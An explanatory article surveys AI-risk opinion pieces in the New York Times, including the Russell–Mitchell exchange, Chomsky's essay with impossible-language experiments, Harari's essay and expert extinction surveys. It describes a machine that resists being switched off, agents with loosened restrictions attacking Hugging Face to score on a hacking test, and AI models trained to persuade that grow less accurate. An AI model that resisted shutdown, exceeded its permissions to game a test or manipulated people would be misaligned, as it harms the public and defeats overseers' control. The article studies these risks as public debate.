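# AI risk in the New York Times opinion pages

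## What do the Times opinion pages publish about AI risk?

The opinion section of The New York Times has published some of the most widely read arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors argued there that chatbots do not think as people do. Later that month the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two technology critics warned of catastrophe. In 2025 the section published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts superhuman AI within years. It also ran an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposing a proposal in Congress to stop US states from regulating AI for a decade. The section has published many other pieces on AI, and their writers disagree widely, including about whether there is a danger at all.

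### Who speaks in the opinion section

Editorials give the view of the editorial board and carry no personal byline. Times staff writers write the columns and mostly pick their own subjects. Thomas Friedman, for instance, has called for the United States and China to cooperate on AI, as NonZero Newsletter noted. Guest essays come from people outside the paper, often with a stake in the subject, such as a professor with a book out or the head of a company. On the opinion podcasts, a columnist interviews a guest and can challenge claims as the guest makes them.

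The Times opinion section is separate from its news reporting, and its editor answers to the publisher, not to the editor in charge of news. Kathleen Kingsbury, the opinion editor in 2021, told CNN that the news pages show "the world as it is" while the opinion pages try to tell readers how it "can and, perhaps, should be" (reprinted in Poynter, 2021). News and opinion about AI are easy to confuse. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about its risks and explained why to the Times, as Fortune (2026) recalled. This was a news interview, so a reporter chose the quotations and supplied the context, whereas in a guest essay he would have made the whole case himself.

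The Times called its guest essays "op-eds" until April 2021, when Kingsbury retired the term. The name "editorial" did not change. "Op-ed" is short for "opposite editorial", after the page's position in the printed paper, and Merriam-Webster dates its first known use to 1970, according to The Washington Times (2021). In the announcement, quoted in TheWrap's *NY Times Rebrands ‘Op-Eds’ as ‘Guest Essays’*, Kingsbury called the term "a relic of an older age" and argued that an online article has no page to sit opposite.

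In 2020, an op-ed by Senator Tom Cotton set off a staff revolt, and Kingsbury's predecessor, James Bennet, lost his job. When asked on CNN whether those controversies lay behind the new label, Kingsbury said no. But Press Watchers' *New York Times says goodbye to ‘op-eds’ and hello to ‘guest essays’* reports that the publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, told staff after Bennet's departure, "I think there's a structural problem with the form itself." So the paper's leadership had doubts about the op-ed well before it dropped the word, whatever the immediate reason for the change.

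### Four terms

A large language model is an AI system that learns to predict text. During training, software feeds it a huge amount of text, compares its prediction of each next word or part of a word with the real one, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make its predictions slightly better. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. They call it an agent when it can also carry out tasks using a web browser or a command line. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models.

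Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. It is hard because developers cannot write a goal directly into a large language model. Instead, they reward behaviour they like, and quite different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training but different behaviour later.

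Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. People often put a percentage on it, but these percentages are personal judgements because there are no past cases to count.

### Russell, Mitchell and the meaning of "intelligence"

Much of the later argument had already appeared in an exchange in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. That October, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's best-known textbook, argued in an op-ed that researchers should redesign AI before it becomes superhuman. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) recommended the op-ed as a good summary of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He explained that Russell fears a powerful machine that nobody can control because its makers developed it badly and tested it too little, and that Russell does not expect machines to become conscious and turn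 on people. Wladawsky-Berger compared the danger with the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

Russell traces the problem to the way engineers have long thought about AI, which he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to reach it. This goes wrong when the objective leaves something out. In one of the book's examples, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it does so with a fast chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The machine also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival, because it cannot fix the oceans while it is off.

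Russell's remedy is to leave the machine unsure what the objective is. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he argued that this uncertainty leads to "more robust, controllable, and deferential" behaviour. A small calculation shows why it might. Suppose a machine assigns a 60% chance to an action being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance to it being worth −10.

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
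- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the action and lets the owner decide, the owner allows it in the good case and switches the machine off in the bad one. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

So the machine does best by letting its owner control the off switch. More generally, if U is the uncertain value of the action, then the value of deferring is E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as high as both E[U] and 0.

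But this assumes the owner has good judgement. If the owner decides wrongly 40% of the time, in both the good case and the bad case, the value of deferring falls to 2, and the machine loses nothing by acting without permission. A machine that is already certain what U is also gains nothing from asking. Russell's proposal therefore works only if the machine stays uncertain and people can tell a good plan from a bad one, which may be hard when the plan comes from something cleverer than they are.

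Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied in the Times a few weeks later. She thought the fear rested on the mistaken idea that intelligence could grow without limit while common sense and values stayed behind. She later argued in an academic paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), that human reasoning is bound up with emotion, the body and culture, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests anyone could separate out a "pure" rationality and scale it up. If she is right, the idea of the ocean machine is incoherent, because anything able to redesign the chemistry of the seas would also have learned that its owners want to keep breathing.

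Mitchell's objection is a good answer to the worry that a machine will misunderstand its instructions. It is a weaker answer to the worry that a machine will understand people and still pursue something else, much as a swindler knows what his victims want and cheats them anyway. To address that worry, Mitchell would need the stronger claim that understanding human values tends to lead a mind to adopt them. Knowledge and values are linked in humans, but that is thin evidence about a machine with a different origin.

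In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell criticized people who dismiss AI risk. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, for example, had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell answered that, by this reasoning, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees either, which is "cold comfort" to animals that survive only because people allow it. He was also surprised that AI researchers themselves had begun to call superhuman AI impossible.

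A Physics Today reviewer of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* admired the writing but thought that too many authors were writing about superintelligence and too few about pressing problems such as algorithmic injustice, the harm that automated decisions already do to particular groups of people. The reviewer could be right about these priorities even if Russell is right about superintelligence, at least while superintelligence remains far away.

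### After ChatGPT

The Times has since published a wide range of opinion. Tyler Austin Harper, a scholar of literature and the environment, argued in January 2024 that panics about extinction recur. A month later, in the Vox podcast interview *A brief history of extinction panics* (2024), he compared the alarm over AI with earlier ones and separated the most outlandish predictions about AI from more plausible problems. This history is a fair reason to be suspicious of one's own dread, but it cannot settle whether AI could cause extinction, because all past alarms about human extinction must have been false for anyone to be here to review them.

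By August 2025 David Wallace-Wells, a staff opinion writer at the Times, was considering whether AI might prove to be rather ordinary. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest statement of that view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published that April. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal, but they reject treating AI as a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

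Wallace-Wells's piece appeared the same month OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. Interest in the normal-technology essay surged after the release, which bothered its authors. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* asks how reliable people's evidence was if one update to one product can change their minds about where AI is heading. The same caution applies when an impressive release makes everybody nervous.

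In October 2025 the journalist Stephen Witt wrote in the Times that the findings of people who test AI systems were alarming. This does not flatly contradict Wallace-Wells, because a technology can take decades to spread through the economy and still do something dangerous in a laboratory this year.

Politicians and former officials use the pages to argue for policy. In December 2025 the paper ran a piece by Senator Amy Klobuchar defending state AI laws (The New York Times, 2025). In May 2026 Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, and Ben Buchanan, who held a similar post under President Biden, co-wrote an essay. They asked for tighter export controls on advanced AI chips and mandatory safety audits of the most capable models, according to AI Law Wiki's entry *News-Ball-Buchanan-Bipartisan-AI-Security-May-2026* (2026).

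Agreement between the parties leaves open what to do about China. After Anthropic's Mythos model raised new worries, Friedman called for cooperation with China, and NonZero Newsletter praised the idea. The newsletter compared the danger to a pandemic, which gives rival countries a selfish reason to work together, and named Buchanan among the younger security experts who seemed "curiously uninterested" in cooperating. A government can combine export controls with cooperation, but withholding chips from a rival will make it harder to win that rival's trust.

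The pages also publish people who have worked at AI companies. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig announced in a guest essay that she had quit OpenAI over the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there helping to guide safety policy and shape how the company built and priced its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported that she did not object to advertising as such but suspected that the company might be losing interest in the larger problems AI poses for society. Her warning is about business incentives and could be true even without superintelligence.

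In a June 2026 Times essay, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, criticised the way OpenAI and Anthropic talk about the dangers of their own products. In *Dear AI Companies*, a podcast episode on the same theme, he called the habit "doom trolling" and told the companies to stop.

### September 2026

Employees of AI companies did not stop talking about an AI apocalypse. As late as March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that had moved on and now used AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. Then on September 9 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI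 safety discussion* (2026) reproduces a post by Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backing him up. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post, which made a very similar complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million by Fortune's count. Hitzig had taken her resignation to the Times, but Coxon reached his audience without a newspaper, and journalists approached him.

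Sceptics answered quickly. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. He expected "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". His example was an OpenAI experiment from that summer. To get a good score on a hacking test, the company loosened the restrictions on a large number of agents, which then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reader objected in the comments that his timescale ignored the pace of progress, since the best models had scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test, early in the year and had solved it by September. Newport's forecast is the weaker part of his case. His argument that companies in a hurry do reckless things doesn't depend on the forecast, and it led him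 to call for outside intervention in the laboratories, which is fairly close to what the people he mocks are asking for.

The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has taught the public to see its engineers as geniuses whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, so journalists repeated the warnings and hardly asked where they came from. Coxon had anticipated this criticism and denied that the fear was a marketing stunt, and resigning from a company is an unlikely way to promote it. But a sincere belief can spread through an industry and still be wrong, and Ball is right that building a technology does not by itself qualify anyone to forecast its effects on the world.

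### The paper's own interest

The Times is suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for copyright infringement. The suit, filed in December 2023, alleges that they copied millions of Times articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. The case is about copying and payment, not whether AI is dangerous, and guest essayists are not parties to it. But readers of Hitzig's attack on OpenAI, or of an essay by the head of OpenAI's chief rival, may want to know about the suit.

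The Times also forbids its opinion contributors to use generative AI. In November 2026, readers tested an essay on family and politics by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. It estimated more than 70%. Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, repeated the test and got the same result. Alpert denied using AI. He said that he knew the rule and that the essay had gone through several rounds of revision with the Times's editors.

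## Can a language model think? Chomsky's essay and the tests of its claims

On March 8, 2023, just over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Times published "The False Promise of ChatGPT", a guest essay by Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull. Chomsky has been the central figure in linguistics since the 1950s, Roberts was a professor of linguistics at Cambridge, and Watumull was director of AI at Oceanit, a Honolulu technology company that published a summary of the essay the same day (Oceanit, 2023). Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull called ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". Like Melanie Mitchell in her 2019 reply to Russell, they thought engineers had misunderstood what human intelligence is.

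Their main argument is that a chatbot can describe and predict but cannot explain, and has no grasp of "what could and could not be the case". *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are ‘marvels of machine learning’* (Bove, 2023) quotes the passage at length. Somebody who has watched a thousand sunrises can predict the next one, but somebody who knows that the Earth turns can also say what would have to change for the sun not to rise. Chomsky and his co-authors added that people reach explanations from small amounts of information, whereas a chatbot needs hundreds of terabytes.

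They also argued that chatbots lack moral judgement. They complained that ChatGPT summarises the standard views on a controversy, refuses to take a side and shifts responsibility to its creators. They compared this with "the banality of evil", Hannah Arendt's phrase about the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, who pleaded that he had followed orders. In their view, programmers had to restrict the chatbot crudely because it cannot reason from moral principles. But if programmers imposed the refusals, they are poor evidence of what the chatbot could do without the restriction. A reply on the left-wing site ZNetwork argued that AI systems can follow moral rules, which they get from programmers or from examples, and that the real problem is who chooses the rules.

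Chomsky and his co-authors feared that machine learning would "degrade our science and debase our ethics" by building a mistaken idea of language and knowledge into technology. Their essay does not warn of extinction.

### Impossible languages

Most of these claims are hard to test because there is no agreed measure of explanation, but one is much easier. Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that these programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". According to Chomsky, children are born with a universal grammar, which rules out most conceivable languages and so lets them learn the real ones quickly. If a machine learns any language equally well, it has no such grammar, and its success with English is not evidence of how people learn English.

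Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, gives a clear example of an impossible rule. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves the third word to the front: "Will the dog bark?" But nobody follows the rule "move the third word", which would turn "The dog in the corner will bark" into "In the dog the corner will bark?" Speakers move the "will" that belongs to the main clause, however many words come before it. In "The dog that will chase the cat will bark" they skip the first "will" and move the second. The real rule depends on how words group into phrases, which linguists call constituents. Rules of this kind turn up everywhere, while no known language has a rule that requires counting past two, as Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible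 Languages?*

People may be able to learn a rule even if it is "impossible" in Chomsky's sense. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) point out in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that adults in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and as fast as the real language. Chomsky's side replies that brain scans showed different regions active, so the subjects were solving a puzzle and not using their language faculty. This is a fair reply, but it means that ease of learning alone cannot settle whether a learner has a human-like language faculty, even when the learner is human.

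The essay linked to only one study as evidence, a 2020 paper by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers. They trained recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind ChatGPT, on unnatural languages such as partly reversed English. The networks still learned to match verbs to their subjects.

### Training models on broken English

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, ran a much larger test. They started from BabyLM, a collection of English text that imitates what a child might hear and read. They altered every sentence by a fixed recipe and trained new copies of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, on each altered collection. The recipes fall into three families:

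- **Shuffles.** Some put the words of each sentence in random order. Others use one fixed order for every sentence of a given length, or shuffle only within small windows.
- **Reversals.** The whole sentence runs backwards, or only the part after a marker does.
- **Counting rules.** The verb loses its ending, and a marker for singular or plural appears four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

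The team measured learning by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts new text well. If a text has N tokens (words or parts of words) and the model gives them probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were picking at random from 20 tokens.

Normal English had lower perplexity than the shuffled languages throughout training. Random shuffles had the highest perplexity, followed by fixed shuffles. The reversed languages came much closer to their English-like control, and the counting languages differed from theirs only slightly, so the researchers looked at the counting markers separately. They calculated each marker's surprisal, which is −log₂ of its probability. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 has a surprisal of 4 bits.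 Surprisal was lowest when the marker came right after the verb. GPT-2 also learned to place it four words later, but not as well.

Kallini and colleagues suspect that the cause is information locality, the tendency in real languages for words that help predict each other to be close together. They think GPT-2 learns such short-range patterns most easily, and shuffling moves those words farther apart.

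These gaps have different implications. A random shuffle adds unpredictable disorder, so even a perfect learner would score worse on it than on English. But a fixed shuffle can be undone, and a perfect learner with unlimited data would do as well on it as on English. GPT-2's trouble with fixed shuffles is therefore a limit of the learner, which counts against the essay's claim that such programs are "by design, unlimited" in what they can learn. It is harder to say whether GPT-2's limits resemble human ones.

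### The linguists' objections

Bowers and Mitchell (2025) defend Chomsky's essay in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. They note that GPT-2 struggled with languages that were random or more complicated than English, such as one made by a fixed shuffle, which has a different word order for every sentence length. It learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that a learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others, so we should expect it to fail on some languages. They are right, but this is an odd way to defend an essay that says such programs are unlimited in what they can learn.

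Futrell and Mahowald, who had worked on the GPT-2 study, answered that every impossible variant was harder to learn than English. Both descriptions fit the results, since the differences were all in the same direction but some were tiny. The two sides disagree about how large a difference would count as human-like, and neither has specified a number.

Hunter's objection is more basic. The study compared a marker four words after the verb with a marker right next to it, so it could only show that GPT-2 learns connections between adjacent words more easily than connections between distant ones. Chomsky's claim is about the difference between distant connections that depend on phrases and those that depend on counting words. A fair test would compare the counting rule with one that puts the marker after the verb's object, however long the object is, as in "He clean the bookshelf S with glee".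 Kallini and Potts (2025) treat this as an open question in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*. They would also like researchers to redesign models, for instance by giving them worse memories, until the models better separate possible from impossible languages.

Testing more languages has not produced agreement. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on 12 languages and found that each real language was easier for the model to learn than all its impossible variants, except that Italian with every pair of words swapped was about as easy as Italian. But the model's perplexity scores did not separate possible languages from impossible ones in general. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three.

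Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a result much more favorable to Chomsky. They tested nine languages and six alterations of each, and GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. In seven of the nine languages, it did at least as well on fully reversed text. Their setup differed in how it split text into tokens and scheduled training, and they admit that such choices could reverse the result, in which case learning curves are weak evidence for either side.

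All these experiments used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with a little over 100 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the extra perplexity of each impossible language compared with its English-like control.

| Alteration | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
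|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | +83.9% | +91.8% | +39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle by length | +58.3% | +36.6% | +17.0% |
| Part of sentence reversed | +9.9% | +6.9% | +2.9% |
| Marker four words after verb | +32.9% | +13.2% | +1.2% |

The counting rule barely lowered the largest model's performance, which is close to the "equal facility" the essay describes. Jia and colleagues think that large models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, which survives any alteration that a reader could undo. But the Llama and Qwen models had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they were given the altered English. An English speaker can learn to read sentences backwards too, but that is weak evidence about whether a baby could learn backwards English as a first language. Testing the essay's claim at this scale would require training a large model on an impossible language from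 the start.

The essay's claim was stronger than its linked evidence supported, and GPT-2's results on shuffled languages contradict it. The claim may be roughly right for reversal and counting, the cases linguists care about more.

### Did language models refute Chomsky?

Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, used language models as evidence against Chomsky's theory in a 2023 paper, *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. Chomsky had long held that children could not learn grammar from what they hear without inborn principles of grammar. Language models have no such principles built in, yet they write grammatical English. Piantadosi concluded that the models are themselves theories of language and are better than Chomsky's.

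Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, replied that the mystery was always how children learn language from so little input. Training data sizes support their point. The full BabyLM collection has about 100 million words, roughly as many as a child encounters, while Llama 3.2 trained on about 9 trillion tokens, some 90,000 times as much. Kodner, Payne and Heinz also argued that a theory must explain as well as predict, and that language models teach us about as much about human language as aeroplanes do about how birds fly.

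Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, agrees that the success of these models does not refute Chomsky's programme, but thinks critics have read Piantadosi carelessly. A trained model corresponds to an adult who already knows a language. The network's architecture before training corresponds to whatever a baby brings to learning a language, and could well express a theory of it.

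Futrell and Mahowald also take a middle position. They do not want models to replace linguistic theory, but they do not accept that a system which learns from strings of words can therefore store only facts about those strings. Chomsky showed in the 1950s that the simple statistical models of the day could not capture grammar, and Futrell and Mahowald think people still apply that conclusion to very different machines. The GPT-2 study supports them in a small way, because it found that the model represented whether the subject was singular or plural, which is a grammatical fact. When the researchers copied internal activity from a sentence with a plural subject into the model as it processed the singular version, its prediction switched to the plural marker.

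"Refute" is still too strong. Language models show that a learner can pick up grammar without an inborn grammar if it gets enough text. But Chomsky started with the question of whether a child could do so from the amount of language a child hears, and that question remains open.

### A proof about what cannot exist

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, answered the essay within days. In a passage reproduced in downes.ca's *The False Promise of Chomskyism* (2023), he put Chomsky among people who think language models are "just a laughable fad" and compared them with those who had dismissed the World Wide Web in 1993. In *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended Chomsky against several critics of the essay, including Aaronson. Aaronson's description was a little unfair, since Chomsky and his co-authors had called chatbots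 "marvels of machine learning" and granted that they help with programming. But they also limited that usefulness to "some narrow domains" and wrote of "ineradicable defects".

The essay's claims have since become hardest to defend in mathematics. In September 2025 Aaronson wrote, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, that AI had helped him with a proof but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper". By August 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more open problems, which Aaronson (2026) lists in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. In November an internal version of Anthropic's Claude proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979, and wrote the whole paper.

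The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For the table that holds the numbers 1 to 9 in order, the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450, as Gil (2026) works out in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*. With known methods, the determinant is easier to compute, even though the permanent looks simpler because it has no minus signs. Computers find determinants quickly even for large tables, but the work in every known add-and-multiply method for the permanent keeps doubling as the table grows, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026). Leslie Valiant conjectured that no sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the table.

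Ifeng's *After the Riemann Hypothesis, the Algebraic P ≠ NP Is Proved* (2026) reported that Claude's paper is 70 pages long and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published its own AI-written proof less than four hours later. The more famous question of whether P equals NP, where computers can use many more operations than adding and multiplying, is still open.

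Valiant's conjecture is about what is impossible. No number of failed recipes could prove it, because it covers every recipe that anyone might ever write. Chomsky and his co-authors say these programs cannot have this kind of knowledge.

They could answer that a proof can show that something is true without showing why. In 1976 mathematicians proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases, and many of their colleagues found the proof unenlightening. The VP ≠ VNP proof seems to offer more than that. Zhang (2026), in *Two AI Companies Announce Proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the Same Day*, reports that Tom Gur at Cambridge thinks the work goes far beyond earlier techniques and provides powerful tools for studying why some computations are hard, though he is unsure how widely they will apply. If other researchers can use the ideas in a proof, it has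 explained something. Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answer, and success there does not guarantee good explanations in history or medicine. But the essay set a limit for these programs in general, which has not held.

The authors could also point out that the systems of 2026 differ from the ChatGPT they wrote about, because developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. But large language models are still at the core of these systems, and the authors had called the defects ineradicable.

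The proof has no bearing on whether Claude works like a human mind, and Chomsky may well be right that it does not. But he and his co-authors wrongly inferred that a system so unlike us must also be severely limited. The reply on ZNetwork objected in 2023 that they had assumed only human methods can reach human-level results. It also expressed concern that readers would conclude that nothing important was going on and see no need for regulation, though a system can need regulation even if it works differently from a human mind.

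## How likely is catastrophe, and how soon? The Harari essay and the Kokotajlo interview

On March 24, 2023, sixteen days after Chomsky's essay, the Times published a guest essay by Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote *Sapiens*, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology. All three thought chatbots were dangerous because they had mastered language.

Harari and his co-authors asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it thought there was a 10% chance it would crash and kill everyone on it. They compared this to a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI researchers, in which half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI systems. Stuff, a South African technology site, quotes both passages.

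The rest of the essay was about culture. Harari, Harris and Raskin argued that law, money and religion are all made of language, so a machine that commands language could "hack and manipulate the operating system of civilization". They called the algorithms behind social media feeds humanity's first contact with AI and thought humanity had lost. They wanted companies to release powerful models no faster than society could absorb them, and compared this to the safety checks on new drugs. Mollman (2023) noted in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’* that they proposed no specific rules and asked world leaders first of all to "buy time".

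### What the researchers answered

The survey was AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts put most questions to only a random subset of respondents.

Three of the questions concerned extinction. In the first, respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the second, they estimated the probability that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely. In the third, they estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause either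 outcome.

AI Impacts ran a larger survey in October 2023. It wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in any of six venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of both surveys. The paper first came out in 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2025.

| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
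|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 47% |
| Loss of control causes it | 162 | 10% | 661 | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 41% |

The essay's "half" therefore matches the question about control, which 162 people answered, not 700. With so few answers, random sampling alone could move a result of 50% by about 8 points either way. The essay's wording is closer to the second question, but at least half the respondents to that question said 5% or less. The first question supports the essay's sentence better, since 48% of 559 people gave at least 10%, although "extremely bad" is vaguer than extinction. That share fell to 38% in the larger survey.

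The median answer to the control question was twice as high as the median for extinction from AI in general, even though losing control is only one way that AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) suggested that this might be chance, since different people answered the two questions and many answers lay near the divide between 5% and 10%. A specific story can also feel more probable than a general one, which is a well-known error of judgement.

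### Half say 10%

Even if half of respondents do say at least 10%, that does not mean the chance is 10%. Suppose ten engineers inspect a plane and half of them put the risk of a crash at 10% or more. The average estimate is 5% if five say 0% and five say 10%, but 49.5% if five say 9% and five say 90%. The 2022 answers to the first question were similarly scattered, with a median of 5%, a mean of 14% and a quarter of respondents at zero.

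Averaging opinions also does not produce a measurement. Giansiracusa (2023), a mathematician at Bentley University, called the plane comparison "wildly misleading" in a thread the day after the essay appeared. Flight safety rests on well-understood physics and extensive data, while he thought the AI estimates were "just made-up numbers". He also thought AI experts were biased, because they benefit when the public believes their technology is enormously powerful. But he agreed with many of the essay's recommendations and with its comparison to drug testing.

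He is right about the numbers, and Grace and colleagues' own survey results show how unreliable they are. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047. For every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the date was 2116.

If engineers have no data on a plane because nobody has ever flown one like it, that is still a reason to keep the public off it until somebody has. The comparison has two more serious flaws. Slowing AI would delay any medicines and other benefits it might bring, which is a bigger loss than one missed trip, and nobody can opt out of a risk to the whole species the way a passenger can decline to fly.

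In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered the charge of bias. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. So the result did not come from people already worried about AI, though the whole field could still share a flattering view of the technology.

People who reject the premise may also have declined to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions, which he thought took the "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Based on a small informal poll, Grace thought perhaps 10% of those who did not reply had similar motives, which would be 8.5% of everyone invited in 2023. If all of them would have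 answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the share giving at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome would fall from 58% to about 53%, and the median would not change.

The results look less alarming when researchers are asked a different question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. The two findings are compatible, since someone can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation. In Grace's survey, 86% of respondents thought misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern.

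A harder challenge comes from "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate forecasting. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at a median of 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. Nobody can yet say whether the experts' greater knowledge of AI matters more here than the superforecasters' greater skill at prediction.

### Can a chatbot change a country's mind?

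Harari's claim about language is easier to test. In 2023 Giansiracusa objected that fluency alone doesn't enable a chatbot to manipulate people, because it would also have to measure how its words affect them, "and it cannot".

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) built a system that did something close to this. Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. In some versions, a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict which replies would persuade people most, chose among several candidate replies. Training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual helped much less.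 The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the more persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate.

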